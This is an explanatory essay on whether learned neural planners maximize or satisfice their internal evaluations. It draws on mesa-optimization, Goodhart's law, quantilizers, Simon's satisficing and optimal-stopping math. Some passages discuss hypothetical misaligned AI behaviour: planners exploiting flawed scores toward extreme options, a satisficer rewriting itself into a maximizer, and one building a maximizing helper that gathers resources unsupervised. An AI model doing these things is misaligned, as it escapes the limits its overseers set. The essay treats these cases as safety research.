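# Whether learned planners maximize or satisfice their internal evaluations

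## What a learned planner is, and what it evaluates

A learned planner is a neural network that acquired a process for forming and selecting future actions through training rather than programming. It compares candidate plans by scoring them, and at some point it has to stop comparing and act. A maximizer keeps searching as long as a higher score is available, then takes the highest-scoring plan. A satisficer accepts the first plan whose score reaches some threshold. It is not obvious which description, if either, fits learned planners well.

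In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes across a small walled grid onto target squares. Partway through its computation, a network playing the game may have formed a thirteen-square route that would bring a box to its target, when a seven-square route also exists. It could keep computing until it completes the shorter route, or it could start pushing. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) built a level with routes of these two lengths and got a network to take the longer one by inserting both routes, almost complete, into its memory. This result alone does not show that the network is a satisficer, because its internal scoring may not depend on route length.

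### How training produces a policy

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is a procedure for setting them. A program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce that error, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would, and repeats this many times.

Reinforcement learning applies this to sequences of decisions. In the standard account, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. Training looks for the policy that brings the largest expected total of rewards. The value function gives the total that the agent can expect from a state *s* if it follows the policy from there on:

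V_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

Here *r₀*, *r₁* and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The Q function does the same for a state together with a first action. Many systems use actor-critic methods, which learn a policy (the actor) and an approximate value function (the critic) together. The actor chooses actions, and the critic's estimates make the actor's training less noisy.

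This procedure does not specify how the network chooses its actions. Gradient descent keeps whatever weight changes increase reward. The trained network may use stored reactions to familiar patterns, look ahead, or do some of both.

### Supplied search and learned search

Programmers have long written search into game-playing systems by hand. A tree search starts from the current position, follows the possible moves and the replies to them, then works back from the positions it reaches to choose a first move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a version of this procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network has two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each move, and the value head predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1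 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search then simulates games from the current position. At each step it selects a move that it has seldom visited, that the policy head rates as probable, and that has led to positions with high predicted values. After the simulations, the program plays either the most visited move or one sampled with probability proportional to its visit count. Training adjusts the policy head to better match the search's choices and the value head to better predict the results of the actual games.

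An outsider can read all of this in AlphaZero's code. Programmers wrote the rule that compares moves and set the search budget. In the 2017 matches against other programs, AlphaZero had one minute per move and searched about 80,000 chess positions a second. The code also shows that AlphaZero makes its final choice based on how often the search visited each move. The predicted value affects that choice only by influencing the number of visits.

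In a learned planner, the learned weights propose plans, compare them and determine when to stop. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, doesn't meet this definition because its programmers wrote its tree search, although it learns the model of the environment that the search uses. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, offer a working test for planning. A network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The test doesn't specify what form the predictions take, so a network without an explicit model of its environment can pass.

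*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) distinguishes external search, which a program outside the language model runs, from internal planning, in which the model writes out possible continuations in its context. Internal planning is closer to learned search because training shapes both what the model considers and when it stops, even though much of the process appears as readable text.

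### Mesa-optimizers, and whether to expect a search module

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the best-known vocabulary for learned search. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function represented explicitly inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, called the base optimizer. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. The base objective is the criterion that training applies to networks, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that the network applies to its own options.

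The definition concerns internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching; the person who designed it did. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network, insofar as it carries out an optimization process, and warn against picturing a little agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that looks for options that "score high", but a satisficer with a demanding threshold does that too, so the definition leaves open whether an optimizer maximizes. When they discuss the dangers, however, they worry about extreme actions that a system takes in trying to *maximize* its mesa-objective, which assumes more than the definition requires.

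Others doubt that trained networks fit the definition so neatly. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a forum post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, argues for expecting a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts rather than a separate search module. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed number of layers once, so it can take only a fixed number of steps, and repeating an operation would require a new copy of it in each successive layer. A network that used *n* layers for *n* steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used them for good heuristics. The post compares the network with good heuristics to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move and relies on habits formed by years of slower calculation.

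The post also cites AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, which reached a rating of 3055 without its tree search, a level the post places above the best human players. The post acknowledges that the bare network could have reached this rating either by simulating moves or by using heuristics that approximate the results of simulation. One reader replied that networks can store many features in the same neurons, which would leave room for repeated copies of a search step. Some researchers expect training to favour search because one compact procedure can replace many special rules.

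The argument from limited space is weakest for recurrent networks, which run the same layers repeatedly, and the authors accept that more recurrence would make them reconsider. The Sokoban network is recurrent. But even if they are right about most networks, the question of maximizing still applies, because it requires only candidate plans and something that ranks them. Both can be spread across a network without a distinct search module.

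### Training reward, reported value and internal evaluation

A program outside the network computes the reward during training, and gradient descent uses it to adjust the weights. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the network's output no longer depends on the reward once training is over. Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to select routes that lead to doors or routes that lead to red things, and it would earn the same reward during training either way. The reward may also fail to capture what the designers wanted.

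A reported value is a number the network outputs, usually from a value head, as a forecast of rewards or results. Whether it influences the choice of action depends on the rest of the system. AlphaZero's tree search uses it to choose moves, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes. In an actor-critic network that acts directly from its policy head, the critic is used only during training, so removing the value head afterwards would not change the network's actions.

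The internal evaluation is the quantity inside the system that determines which candidate plan it chooses. This quantity need not be an output, and it is not labeled. In the Sokoban network, the training reward, the internal evaluation and the value head's output all differ. The training reward deducts 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the activations that determine the route do not encode its length. The value head probably estimates length by counting the squares marked on the route.

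Whether a learned planner maximizes or satisfices depends on how it uses its internal evaluation. A network that passes over the move with the highest reported value may still be maximizing a different quantity. However, *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, another forum post, quotes the observation that any mapping from inputs to outputs can be rewritten as a search for the minimum of some function, so every system "maximizes" something in this sense. Saying that a network maximizes a quantity is informative only if the network computes that quantity and uses it to choose, or, as the same passage suggests, if assuming a deliberate search for extremes predicts the system's behaviour better than its past actions do.

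### Why a wrong evaluation does most harm at its extremes

Maximizing a planner's internal evaluation would be harmless if the evaluation matched what people wanted in every case, but learned evaluations are unlikely to be that good. Edge instantiation is the tendency of strong optimization to land on extreme options that score high but that nobody intended. The Alignment Forum's entry on *edge instantiation* illustrates it with an early proposal by Bill Hibbard to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the result would be a universe tiled with microscopic smiley faces. Vague wording is part of the problem, but a score that counts smiles also leaves their size free, so the smallest smiles give the highest count. A planner that stopped at a good enough option might never reach the microscopic faces, since ordinary smiling people also score well. The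 entry warns against relying on this, because if an earlier stage that suggests plans favours extreme ones, a satisficer may accept an extreme plan that passes its threshold.

How much harm a planner does by choosing the options its evaluation scores highest depends on the errors in those scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers a proxy score, a true goal and the discrepancy between them. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large amounts of true value (the discrepancy has the "heavier tail"), the highest scores go mostly to options with large errors, and selecting harder for a high score can lower the expected true value. If the true goal has the heavier tail, selecting harder remains useful. The paper is about selecting trained models by a proxy, but selecting plans by an internal score has the same form, so maximizing a flawed evaluation is not always worse than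 satisficing on it. Earlier results often assumed that the goal and the error are independent. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and still finds an example of over-optimization when the error has a heavy tail and the goal does not.

### How researchers look inside a network

Researchers have to look for an internal evaluation among a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from these activations. For each possible answer *k*, it computes a score *l_k* = *w_k* · *g*, where *g* is a list of activations and *w_k* is a list of weights that the probe learns from examples. Bush and colleagues ran a Sokoban network for 3,000 episodes and trained probes to predict, for every square, whether a box would leave it and, if so, in which direction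 the next one would go. Probes given the activations did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the network, not the probe, had computed the answer.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information a probe finds, which the probe alone cannot show. The researcher saves an activation from a run on one input and copies it into a run on another. If the second output shifts towards the first, the activation affects the output. Bush and colleagues used a similar method, adding a probe's weights *w_k* to the activations. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network takes the short one by default, and edited its activations to mark squares on the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. Editing the final layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box along it in 80.6%, compared with 27.8% and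 4.1% for random edits of similar size.

In an ablation, researchers set some of a network's activations to zero, or to an average, and measure what the network can no longer do. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 channels (grids of activations that cover the board) where they believed the network kept its plans, and the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To check whether this difference was due only to the number of channels erased, they also erased a random 37 of the 59, and the share still fell by 41.3%.

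These experiments locate plans, but not the score that ranks them. Bush and colleagues edited the activations to write a different plan into the network, but the edit's success doesn't show why the network had favoured the short route. To find the internal evaluation, a researcher has to keep the candidate plans fixed, change only the quantity that supposedly ranks them, and see whether the choice changes. Finding the stopping rule requires another experiment, in which a better candidate appears after the network already has one that works.

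## Maximizing, satisficing and the rules between them

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon challenged the idea that a rational decision-maker considers every option, ranks every outcome and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations, and he proposed procedures simple enough for them to carry out. The simplest classes every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A person selling a house, for example, might set an aspiration level of $15,000 and regard any price above it as satisfactory.

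Simon expected the objection that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. He answered in part that offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He extended this to options that people have to look for, suggesting that people who examine alternatives in sequence take the first satisfactory one. A chess player who finds a forced mate, for example, usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. In 1956 Simon called this behaviour satisficing and contrasted it with optimizing.

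Satisficing can save a lot of work. Sixteen chess moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried two middle-game positions and found that a player looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position could examine fewer than 100 lines of play. The player's evaluation could also be cruder, because it only had to detect when a position changed between won, drawn and lost.

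Simon proposed that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A more persistent searcher might instead keep its level and consider a wider set of options. These adjustments make a planner harder to classify, since one with a high but falling level may reject good plans early in its search and accept mediocre ones later.

### Six selection rules

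Let *x₁*, *x₂*, … be candidate plans in the order in which the proposal process produces them, and let *U(x)* be the internal evaluation of plan *x*. A global maximizer chooses from the whole set of candidates, *C*:

x* = argmax U(x), over all x in C

"Argmax" means the option at which a quantity is greatest. The planner is guaranteed to find it only if it scores every candidate or has proof that the unscored ones cannot score higher.

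A best-of-*n* planner scores only the first *n* candidates and chooses the highest-scoring one. Its search budget sets *n*, and it uses the whole budget even if an excellent plan comes first.

A satisficer with aspiration level τ chooses *x_t*, where

t = the smallest i such that U(x_i) ≥ τ

This does not specify what happens if no candidate reaches τ. In *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved* (2024), the decision-maker then takes the last option in the sequence. In *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021), the decision-maker searches the whole menu and can then choose the best option. Simon's solution was to lower the aspiration level or look for more options.

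The planner needs the fallback if it must always act. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2022), in *Decisions over Sequences*, study decision-makers who see an endless sequence of options drawn from a finite set and must always decide after finitely many. A satisficer without a fallback would search forever if no option in the sequence were satisfactory. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee also prove that any procedure that always reaches a decision has a single limit on how far it can search, whatever the sequence, so in their setting a satisficer that always decides has a search budget even if nobody set one.

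A quantilizer chooses at random from the better options. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the idea in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution *D*, such as the probability that a human would take each action. It sorts the actions by score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the probability, and draws an action from that fraction. If several actions tie at the cutoff, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their base probabilities.

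The random draw limits the harm from costs that the score leaves out. A quantilizer chooses any plan *x* with probability at most *D(x)/q*. If *c(x)* is a hidden cost that is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)c(x) = (1/q) E_D[c]

where *Q(x)* is the probability that the quantilizer chooses *x*. With *q* = 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most ten times that of drawing from *D* directly. Taking the best of *n* random draws from *D* has a similar limit, with *n* in place of 1/*q*, because a plan can win only if one of the draws produced it.

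*when to use quantilization*, a forum post that restates Taylor's results, explains that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any rule that multiplies no action's base probability by more than 1/*q*. But quantilizing is a good choice only under certain assumptions about what the score leaves out. If the omitted effects can be very good but only moderately bad, choosing the highest-scoring action may be better. If they can be unboundedly good or bad, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

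Local improvement starts with one plan and compares it with its neighbours, such as plans that differ from it by a single step. The planner moves to the best neighbour if it scores higher than the current plan, and repeats this until no neighbour does. It ends at a local maximum, which may score far below the global one.

Finally, a planner may take the first complete plan it finds, regardless of its score. The Sokoban network may choose between routes in roughly this way. This rule is equivalent to satisficing on a score of 1 for complete plans and 0 for incomplete ones, so whether the planner evaluates plans at all depends partly on whether checking for completeness counts as evaluation.

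### The rules applied to ten plans

Suppose a planner proposes the ten plans below in numerical order. Each plan's neighbours are the ones directly before and after it. Only the quantilizer uses the base probability.

| Plan | Score | Complete? | Base probability |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 35 | No | 10% |
| 2 | 48 | Yes | 15% |
| 3 | 61 | Yes | 15% |
| 4 | 55 | Yes | 10% |
| 5 | 74 | Yes | 10% |
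| 6 | 82 | Yes | 10% |
| 7 | 78 | Yes | 10% |
| 8 | 66 | Yes | 10% |
| 9 | 96 | Yes | 2% |
| 10 | 88 | Yes | 8% |

The global maximizer chooses plan 9. With a budget of six plans, best-of-*n* chooses plan 6. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 70 chooses plan 5 and never scores plan 6. Local improvement from plan 1 climbs to plan 3 and stops because plan 4 is worse. The planner that takes the first complete plan chooses plan 2.

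A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 draws from the top 20% of the base distribution, which is made up of exactly plans 9, 10 and 6. It chooses plan 6 in 50% of cases, plan 10 in 40% and plan 9 in 10%. Its average score is 85.8, compared with 64.3 for random draws from the base distribution and 96 for the global maximizer.

With different settings, several of these choices would coincide. Best-of-*n* matches the global maximizer once *n* reaches nine. Local improvement finds plan 9 if it starts from plan 8 or plan 10. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 40 takes plan 2, as does the planner that ignores scores. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.02 always picks plan 9. An experimenter can therefore infer little about a planner's rule from a single choice without also knowing its budget, threshold, starting point and order of search.

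### Thresholds and scores that blur the distinction

If the aspiration level rises to 92, only plan 9 passes, so the satisficer and the global maximizer choose the same plan, although the satisficer stops at plan 9 while the maximizer must also rule out plan 10. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) deliberately uses such a threshold for a learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Setting the learner's aspiration level midway between the best and second-best averages makes satisficing equivalent to optimizing, because only the best option is good enough.

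At an aspiration level of 97, no plan passes, so the fallback determines the choice. A satisficer that defaults to the last option takes plan 10, and one that defaults to the best it has seen takes plan 9. Shinriki and colleagues study a learner without such a fallback. It multiplies each option's share of past trials by the amount by which its average reward exceeds the aspiration level. When every option falls short, this product is negative but closest to zero for options with few trials, so the learner keeps switching to the option it has tried least. In their simulations, adjusting an unattainable aspiration level to fit the evidence reduced the learner's losses.

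A maximizer can also resemble a satisficer if its evaluation saturates, meaning that the score stops rising while outcomes still differ. For example, when a game engine that scores moves by its chance of winning is far ahead, it might give 0.9992 to a strong attacking move and 0.9993 to a slack move that gives away material. The engine maximizes its score by playing the slack move, but someone judging it by its margin of victory would conclude that it had settled for good enough. AlphaZero's value head likewise does not score a larger win higher than a smaller one.

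The ten plans give a simple version of this. If the evaluation caps every score at 70, plans 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10 tie for the maximum. A maximizer with information about the cap can stop at plan 5, as the satisficer does. Without that information, it will score all ten plans and then need some way to break the tie. Such a tie could also explain the Sokoban network's thirteen-square route.

With a yes-or-no goal, every successful plan is a maximum, so the order of search determines which one the planner takes. Simon's chess player with a forced mate is in this position, and Simon admitted that predicting which mate the player would choose requires a theory of the order in which people examine moves. When success is uncertain and the planner scores plans by their *probability* of success, a maximizer still has reason to raise that probability from 0.99 to 0.999. In *Satisficers want to become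 maximisers*, a 2011 forum post, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an agent with a limited paperclip goal that obsessively counts the paperclips it has already made, whereas a satisficer that needed only 90% confidence would stop counting once it reached that level.

### Can a satisficer choose to maximize?

Armstrong's main argument is that becoming a maximizer is an easy way for a satisficer able to modify itself to reach its aspiration level, the expected utility it aims for. A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, so becoming a maximizer should produce at least as much expected utility as remaining a satisficer. If the satisficer's other plans are complicated and rewriting itself is simple, Armstrong expects it to rewrite itself.

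Some readers replied that a satisficer already expecting to reach its level has no reason to become a maximizer. Another reader gave an example of a satisficer that does have a reason. Sally, a satisficer who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she receives eight paperclips. If she wins, she can accept nine or refuse them and receive ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is enough, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She can therefore reach her level only by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

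The example depends on what Sally's threshold applies to. Simon's 1953 draft, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, had already separated several possibilities. An option may qualify because all its possible outcomes are good enough, because its expected value is, or because the probability of a bad outcome is low. Sally's threshold applies to the expected value, so a tenth paperclip if she wins can make up for getting only eight if she loses. Suppose instead that her utility stops rising at nine, so she values each outcome at min(paperclips, 9). She then gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, because her expected utility is 8.5 either way. Another reader noted that the two versions also treat gambles differently. A threshold on expected paperclips can accept a tiny chance of an enormous number, while a cap on each outcome makes that gamble nearly worthless.

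Readers also discussed whether a satisficer is a separate kind of agent. One defined a new utility *V* that is 1 if *U* exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and pointed out that satisficing on *U* then becomes maximizing the expected value of *V*. This is mathematically valid, but it moves the threshold from the planner's stopping rule into its evaluation. In a learned planner, these are different mechanisms. One network may compute a detailed score and stop once that score is high enough, while another may compute only whether a plan succeeds and search for the plan most likely to succeed.

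Self-modification is also irrelevant to a planner that cannot represent it. The Sokoban network's candidate plans are routes across a grid, none of which would turn the network into a maximizer. A system that can write and run programs has more options. One reader of Armstrong's post worried that such a satisficer would build a maximizing helper to gather resources, and that the helper would keep gathering them unsupervised after the satisficer had what it needed. A threshold does not rule this out, because it only sets a minimum score, and the order of search or a tie-break determines which passing plan the system chooses.

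There are two ways to make such plans less attractive. A target with an upper limit penalizes overshooting, so a maximizing helper might cause the agent to miss it. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* describes work on agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given target. Quantilizers instead rely on the base distribution. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid handing control to a maximizer if that action is bizarre under the base distribution, even when it would score very well. The protection is only as good as the distribution, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers perform badly in repeated games. One reason is that the cost limit weakens each time the agent quantilizes. Over ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1, the probability of a particular sequence could rise by a factor of up to 10¹⁰.

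### Four tests that separate the rules

The table below shows how four separate changes to the ten-plan example affect the choices: adding an eleventh plan with a score of 99, reversing the order, raising the budget from six plans to ten, and making plan 9 bizarre by cutting its base probability from 2% to 0.2%. Plan 11 has a base probability of 2%, which is subtracted from plan 1's. When plan 9 becomes bizarre, the 1.8 percentage points it loses are added to plan 1's.

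| Rule | Original | Better plan added last | Order reversed | Budget raised | Plan 9 made bizarre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global maximizer | 9 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Best of *n* | 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Satisficer, level 70 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 | 6, 10 or 9 | 11 in 10% of cases | No change | No change | 9 falls from 10% to 1% |
| Local improvement | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
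| First complete plan | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

Adding a better option late shows whether the planner had already stopped. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee call an opening run of options "sufficient" if every possible continuation leads to the same choice. Plans 1 to 5 are sufficient for the satisficer, and plans 1 to 6 are sufficient for best-of-*n*. Plan 11 therefore comes too late to distinguish these two rules, but a plan with a score of 99 in sixth place would change best-of-*n*'s choice but not the satisficer's.

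Reversing the order identifies planners that depend on which option comes first. It doesn't affect the global maximizer or the quantilizer, since both use the whole list. But it doesn't distinguish the satisficer from the planner that takes the first complete plan, because both would take plan 10, which is complete and good enough. To distinguish them, the experimenter could restore the original order and lower plan 5's score to 65. The satisficer would then continue to plan 6, while the other planner would still take plan 2.

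Best-of-*n* is the easiest rule to detect by increasing the budget, because its choice improves as it scores more plans. A satisficer that has already found an acceptable plan leaves the extra budget unused. But if the original budget was too small to find one, more search may improve its choice too, so the experimenter should first check that the original budget was large enough. Local improvement may also benefit if the planner uses the extra computation to start again from a different plan.

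Making the highest-scoring plan bizarre tests whether the planner responds to how unusual a plan is, apart from its score. The experimenter must keep that plan's position in the search order fixed. Otherwise, a planner that generates ordinary plans first may reach the bizarre one later or not at all, and the change in search order will look like caution.

### Why easy tasks are not enough

If plan 9 came first and had a base probability of at least 20%, all six rules would choose it every time: the global maximizer, best-of-*n*, the satisficer, the planner that takes the first complete plan, local improvement and the quantilizer. Local improvement would have no better plan to move to, and plan 9 alone would fill the top 20% of the distribution, from which the quantilizer samples.

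Training can make this situation common. As AlphaZero's policy head improves, it assigns higher probability to good moves before the search begins. If a learned planner's proposal process improves in the same way, its first plan on a familiar problem will often be its best. High performance on such problems would show that its proposals are good, but not whether the planner would have kept searching after finding a merely acceptable plan.

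Collecting more choices may not distinguish a satisficer from a maximizer. An experimenter could remove plans from the original list, keep the rest in order and record what the satisficer chooses each time. Because the satisficer always takes the earliest passing plan available, its choices would match those of a maximizer that ranked the passing plans 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, in that order. *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024) reaches a related conclusion about players who choose one of their *k* best options. Choice data can refute the claim that players choose this way, but data that fit the claim cannot show whether they considered only some of the options or went through them in order.

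Observing the search provides information that the final choice does not. In *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (2024), people could adapt an existing solution or exchange it for another, and the researchers recorded which of the two they checked. When adapting posed no problem, participants who usually checked whether it would work rarely went on to check the alternative. They did so in 11.9% of trials when the alternative was feasible and 9.5% when it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The analysis was exploratory and concerned people, but the same measurement would be useful for a network. After the network has formed an acceptable plan, the experimenter can look for further computation on a better one, provided that the better plan is within the search budget and scores higher on the internal evaluation.

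## How close a limited search comes to its own best score

On a hard problem no planner can score every plan, so even a maximizer usually falls short of the highest possible score. A maximizer with a small search budget can therefore look like a satisficer, although a small budget and an aspiration level have different effects on how extreme the chosen plan is.

Suppose each candidate plan's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A best-of-*n* planner that considers ten plans chooses one that scores 1.54 on average. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 1 and no limit on the number of plans averages almost the same, 1.53, after scoring an average of 6.3 plans. But in about 18% of cases all ten of the best-of-*n* planner's plans score below 1, and it takes a plan that the satisficer would reject.

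A maximizer's choices stay moderate only while its search budget is small. If both planners can score a million plans, the best-of-*n* planner's average rises to 4.86, while the satisficer's stays at 1.53. The satisficer may still choose an extreme plan, but only about one passing plan in 5,000 scores above 4, whereas the best of a million almost always does.

### Why more candidates add so little

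The top score among *n* plans is below some level *v* only if all *n* scores are. If *F(v)* is the probability that one plan scores below *v*, the probability that they all do is *F(v)ⁿ*. From this, Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the average top score:

E[top score] = ∫ v · n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv

Here *f* is the density of a single score. For normal scores, the integral is 1.54 standard deviations for ten plans, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million. Going from ten plans to 1,000 adds 1.70, and the next 999,000 plans add only 1.62.

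The growth is slow because high scores quickly become rare. About one plan in 6 scores more than 1 standard deviation above the mean, one in 44 more than 2, one in 741 more than 3, one in 32,000 more than 4 and one in 3.5 million more than 5. Each further standard deviation therefore requires a larger multiple of the previous search, from 7 times as many plans to get from 1 to 2 up to 110 times as many to get from 4 to 5. The normal density at a score *v* is proportional to *e*^(−*v*²/2), so the top score among *n* plans grows roughly as √(2 ln *n*), though this formula is somewhat too high for small *n*.

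A limited search can therefore come fairly close to the best score while almost never finding the best plan. Suppose a problem has a million possible plans, the best of which scores 4.86 on average. A planner that scores 1,000 of them at random reaches 3.24, two-thirds of the way from the average plan to the best, but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the best one. A planner that scores ten gets almost a third of the way.

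These figures depend on the shape of the distribution. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten plans averages 0.91, so further search can add at most 0.09 on average. If the chance of exceeding a high score is inversely proportional to the square of that score, a hundredfold increase in candidates raises the top score about tenfold. AlphaZero's value head has a ceiling, so its scores can't keep rising as normally distributed scores do, but other internal evaluations may not have one.

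### When each look has a price

The best-of-*n* planner is not penalized for using its whole budget. Suppose instead that each plan it scores subtracts *c* from its final score, and that it wants to maximize the result. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a general version of this problem. A searcher named Pandora faces closed boxes that contain unknown rewards. She pays to open each box, can stop at any time, and keeps the best reward she has found.

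If the boxes are alike and open without delay, the solution is short. Let *y* be the best score so far and *X* the score of the next plan. Looking at that plan helps only if *X* exceeds *y*, so the average gain is E[(X − y)⁺], where the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. This gain shrinks as *y* rises. At one particular level, *z*, it exactly equals the cost:

E[(X − z)⁺] = c

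Another look is worth the effort only while the best score so far is below *z*. Once a plan scores above *z*, no later look will be worth it, because the best score so far can never fall. The planner should therefore accept the first plan that scores above *z*. Weitzman calls *z* the reservation price. For normal scores, the left-hand side is φ(z) − z[1 − Φ(z)], where φ is the normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a score below *z*.

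| Threshold *z* | Cost per look | Average number of looks | Average score accepted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.083 | 6.3 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 0.0085 | 44 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.00038 | 741 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 0.0000071 | 31,574 | 4.23 |

A planner that maximizes score minus a search penalty therefore behaves exactly like a satisficer with aspiration level *z*. Its average score after the penalty is also *z*. When *z* is 2, for example, it accepts an average score of 2.37 and loses about 0.37 to the penalty, because it examines an average of 44 candidates at 0.0085 each.

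Here an optimizing calculation produces the same behaviour as satisficing, which Simon contrasted with optimizing, so seeing a planner stop at a good enough plan does not show which of the two it is doing. Changing the penalty for scoring each plan helps to tell them apart. If the penalty falls to a tenth of its original value, a maximizer that takes it into account raises its threshold from 2 to about 2.77 and its average search from 44 plans to about 350. A satisficer with a fixed aspiration level of 2 keeps searching the same way. As the penalty approaches zero, the maximizer's threshold rises without limit, and with a finite set of plans it ends up scoring all of them.

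A fixed threshold also finds better plans than a fixed budget for the same average amount of search. A planner with a threshold of 2 scores 44 plans on average and accepts plans with an average score of 2.37, while the best of exactly 44 plans averages about 2.20. The threshold planner does better because it stops once it finds a good plan, which leaves more search for cases where the early plans are poor.

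Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied this to language models. They treated each response as a box and its score from a reward model (a separate network trained to rate responses) as the contents. They generated 960 responses for each of 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model, then compared fixed best-of-*n* with a program that checked after each response whether to continue. For all but the lowest quality targets, the program needed 15–35% fewer responses to reach the same quality, with the largest reductions at the highest targets.

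In the study by Kalayci and colleagues, a program outside the language model decides when to stop, so the results are not evidence about learned stopping rules. The study found that reward scores varied too much between prompts for any fixed score to serve as a threshold for all of them, so it compared each response with an estimate of the 99th percentile for its own prompt. A learned planner with one fixed aspiration level would have the same trouble unless its internal evaluation adjusted to the difficulty of the problem.

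The program also has to learn the distribution of scores as it goes. It estimates an upper limit for the right threshold and stops when the best response exceeds that limit. The limit tends to fall as responses accumulate because the margin for uncertainty narrows. An observer might take this for Simon's falling aspiration level. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation prices remain optimal under a large class of learning rules, so a threshold can make sense even if the searcher doesn't know the distribution in advance.

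Weitzman's assumption that Pandora can only take a box she has opened matters more. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, lets the searcher take one unopened box, which saves the cost of inspecting it, and finds that both the order of search and the stopping rule may change. A learned planner that sometimes acts on a familiar reaction without evaluating it would be closer to Doval's searcher than to Weitzman's. For a planner that improves one plan by small steps, Grassi (2026), in *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, gives a similar rule, which is to stop when the gain from further planning no longer exceeds its cost. Grassi calls this satisficing, although under the paper's assumptions it also maximizes the agent's payoff after computing costs.

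### What the winning score hides

So far only the score has mattered. If the internal evaluation is an imperfect estimate of something else, such as the reward a plan would earn in training or its value to the designers, then the score is *S* = *V* + ε, where *V* is the plan's value by the chosen standard and ε is the error. The same plan can have a small error by one standard and a large one by the other.

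Let the value *V* and the error ε be independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score *V* + ε then has variance 2, and the best of 1,000 plans scores 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 on average. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each contributes an average of 2.29 to the winning score. The search still helps, because the chosen plan is on average 2.29 standard deviations better than the mean, but a planner with no error would have gained 3.24. The average winning score is also twice the average value of the chosen plan.

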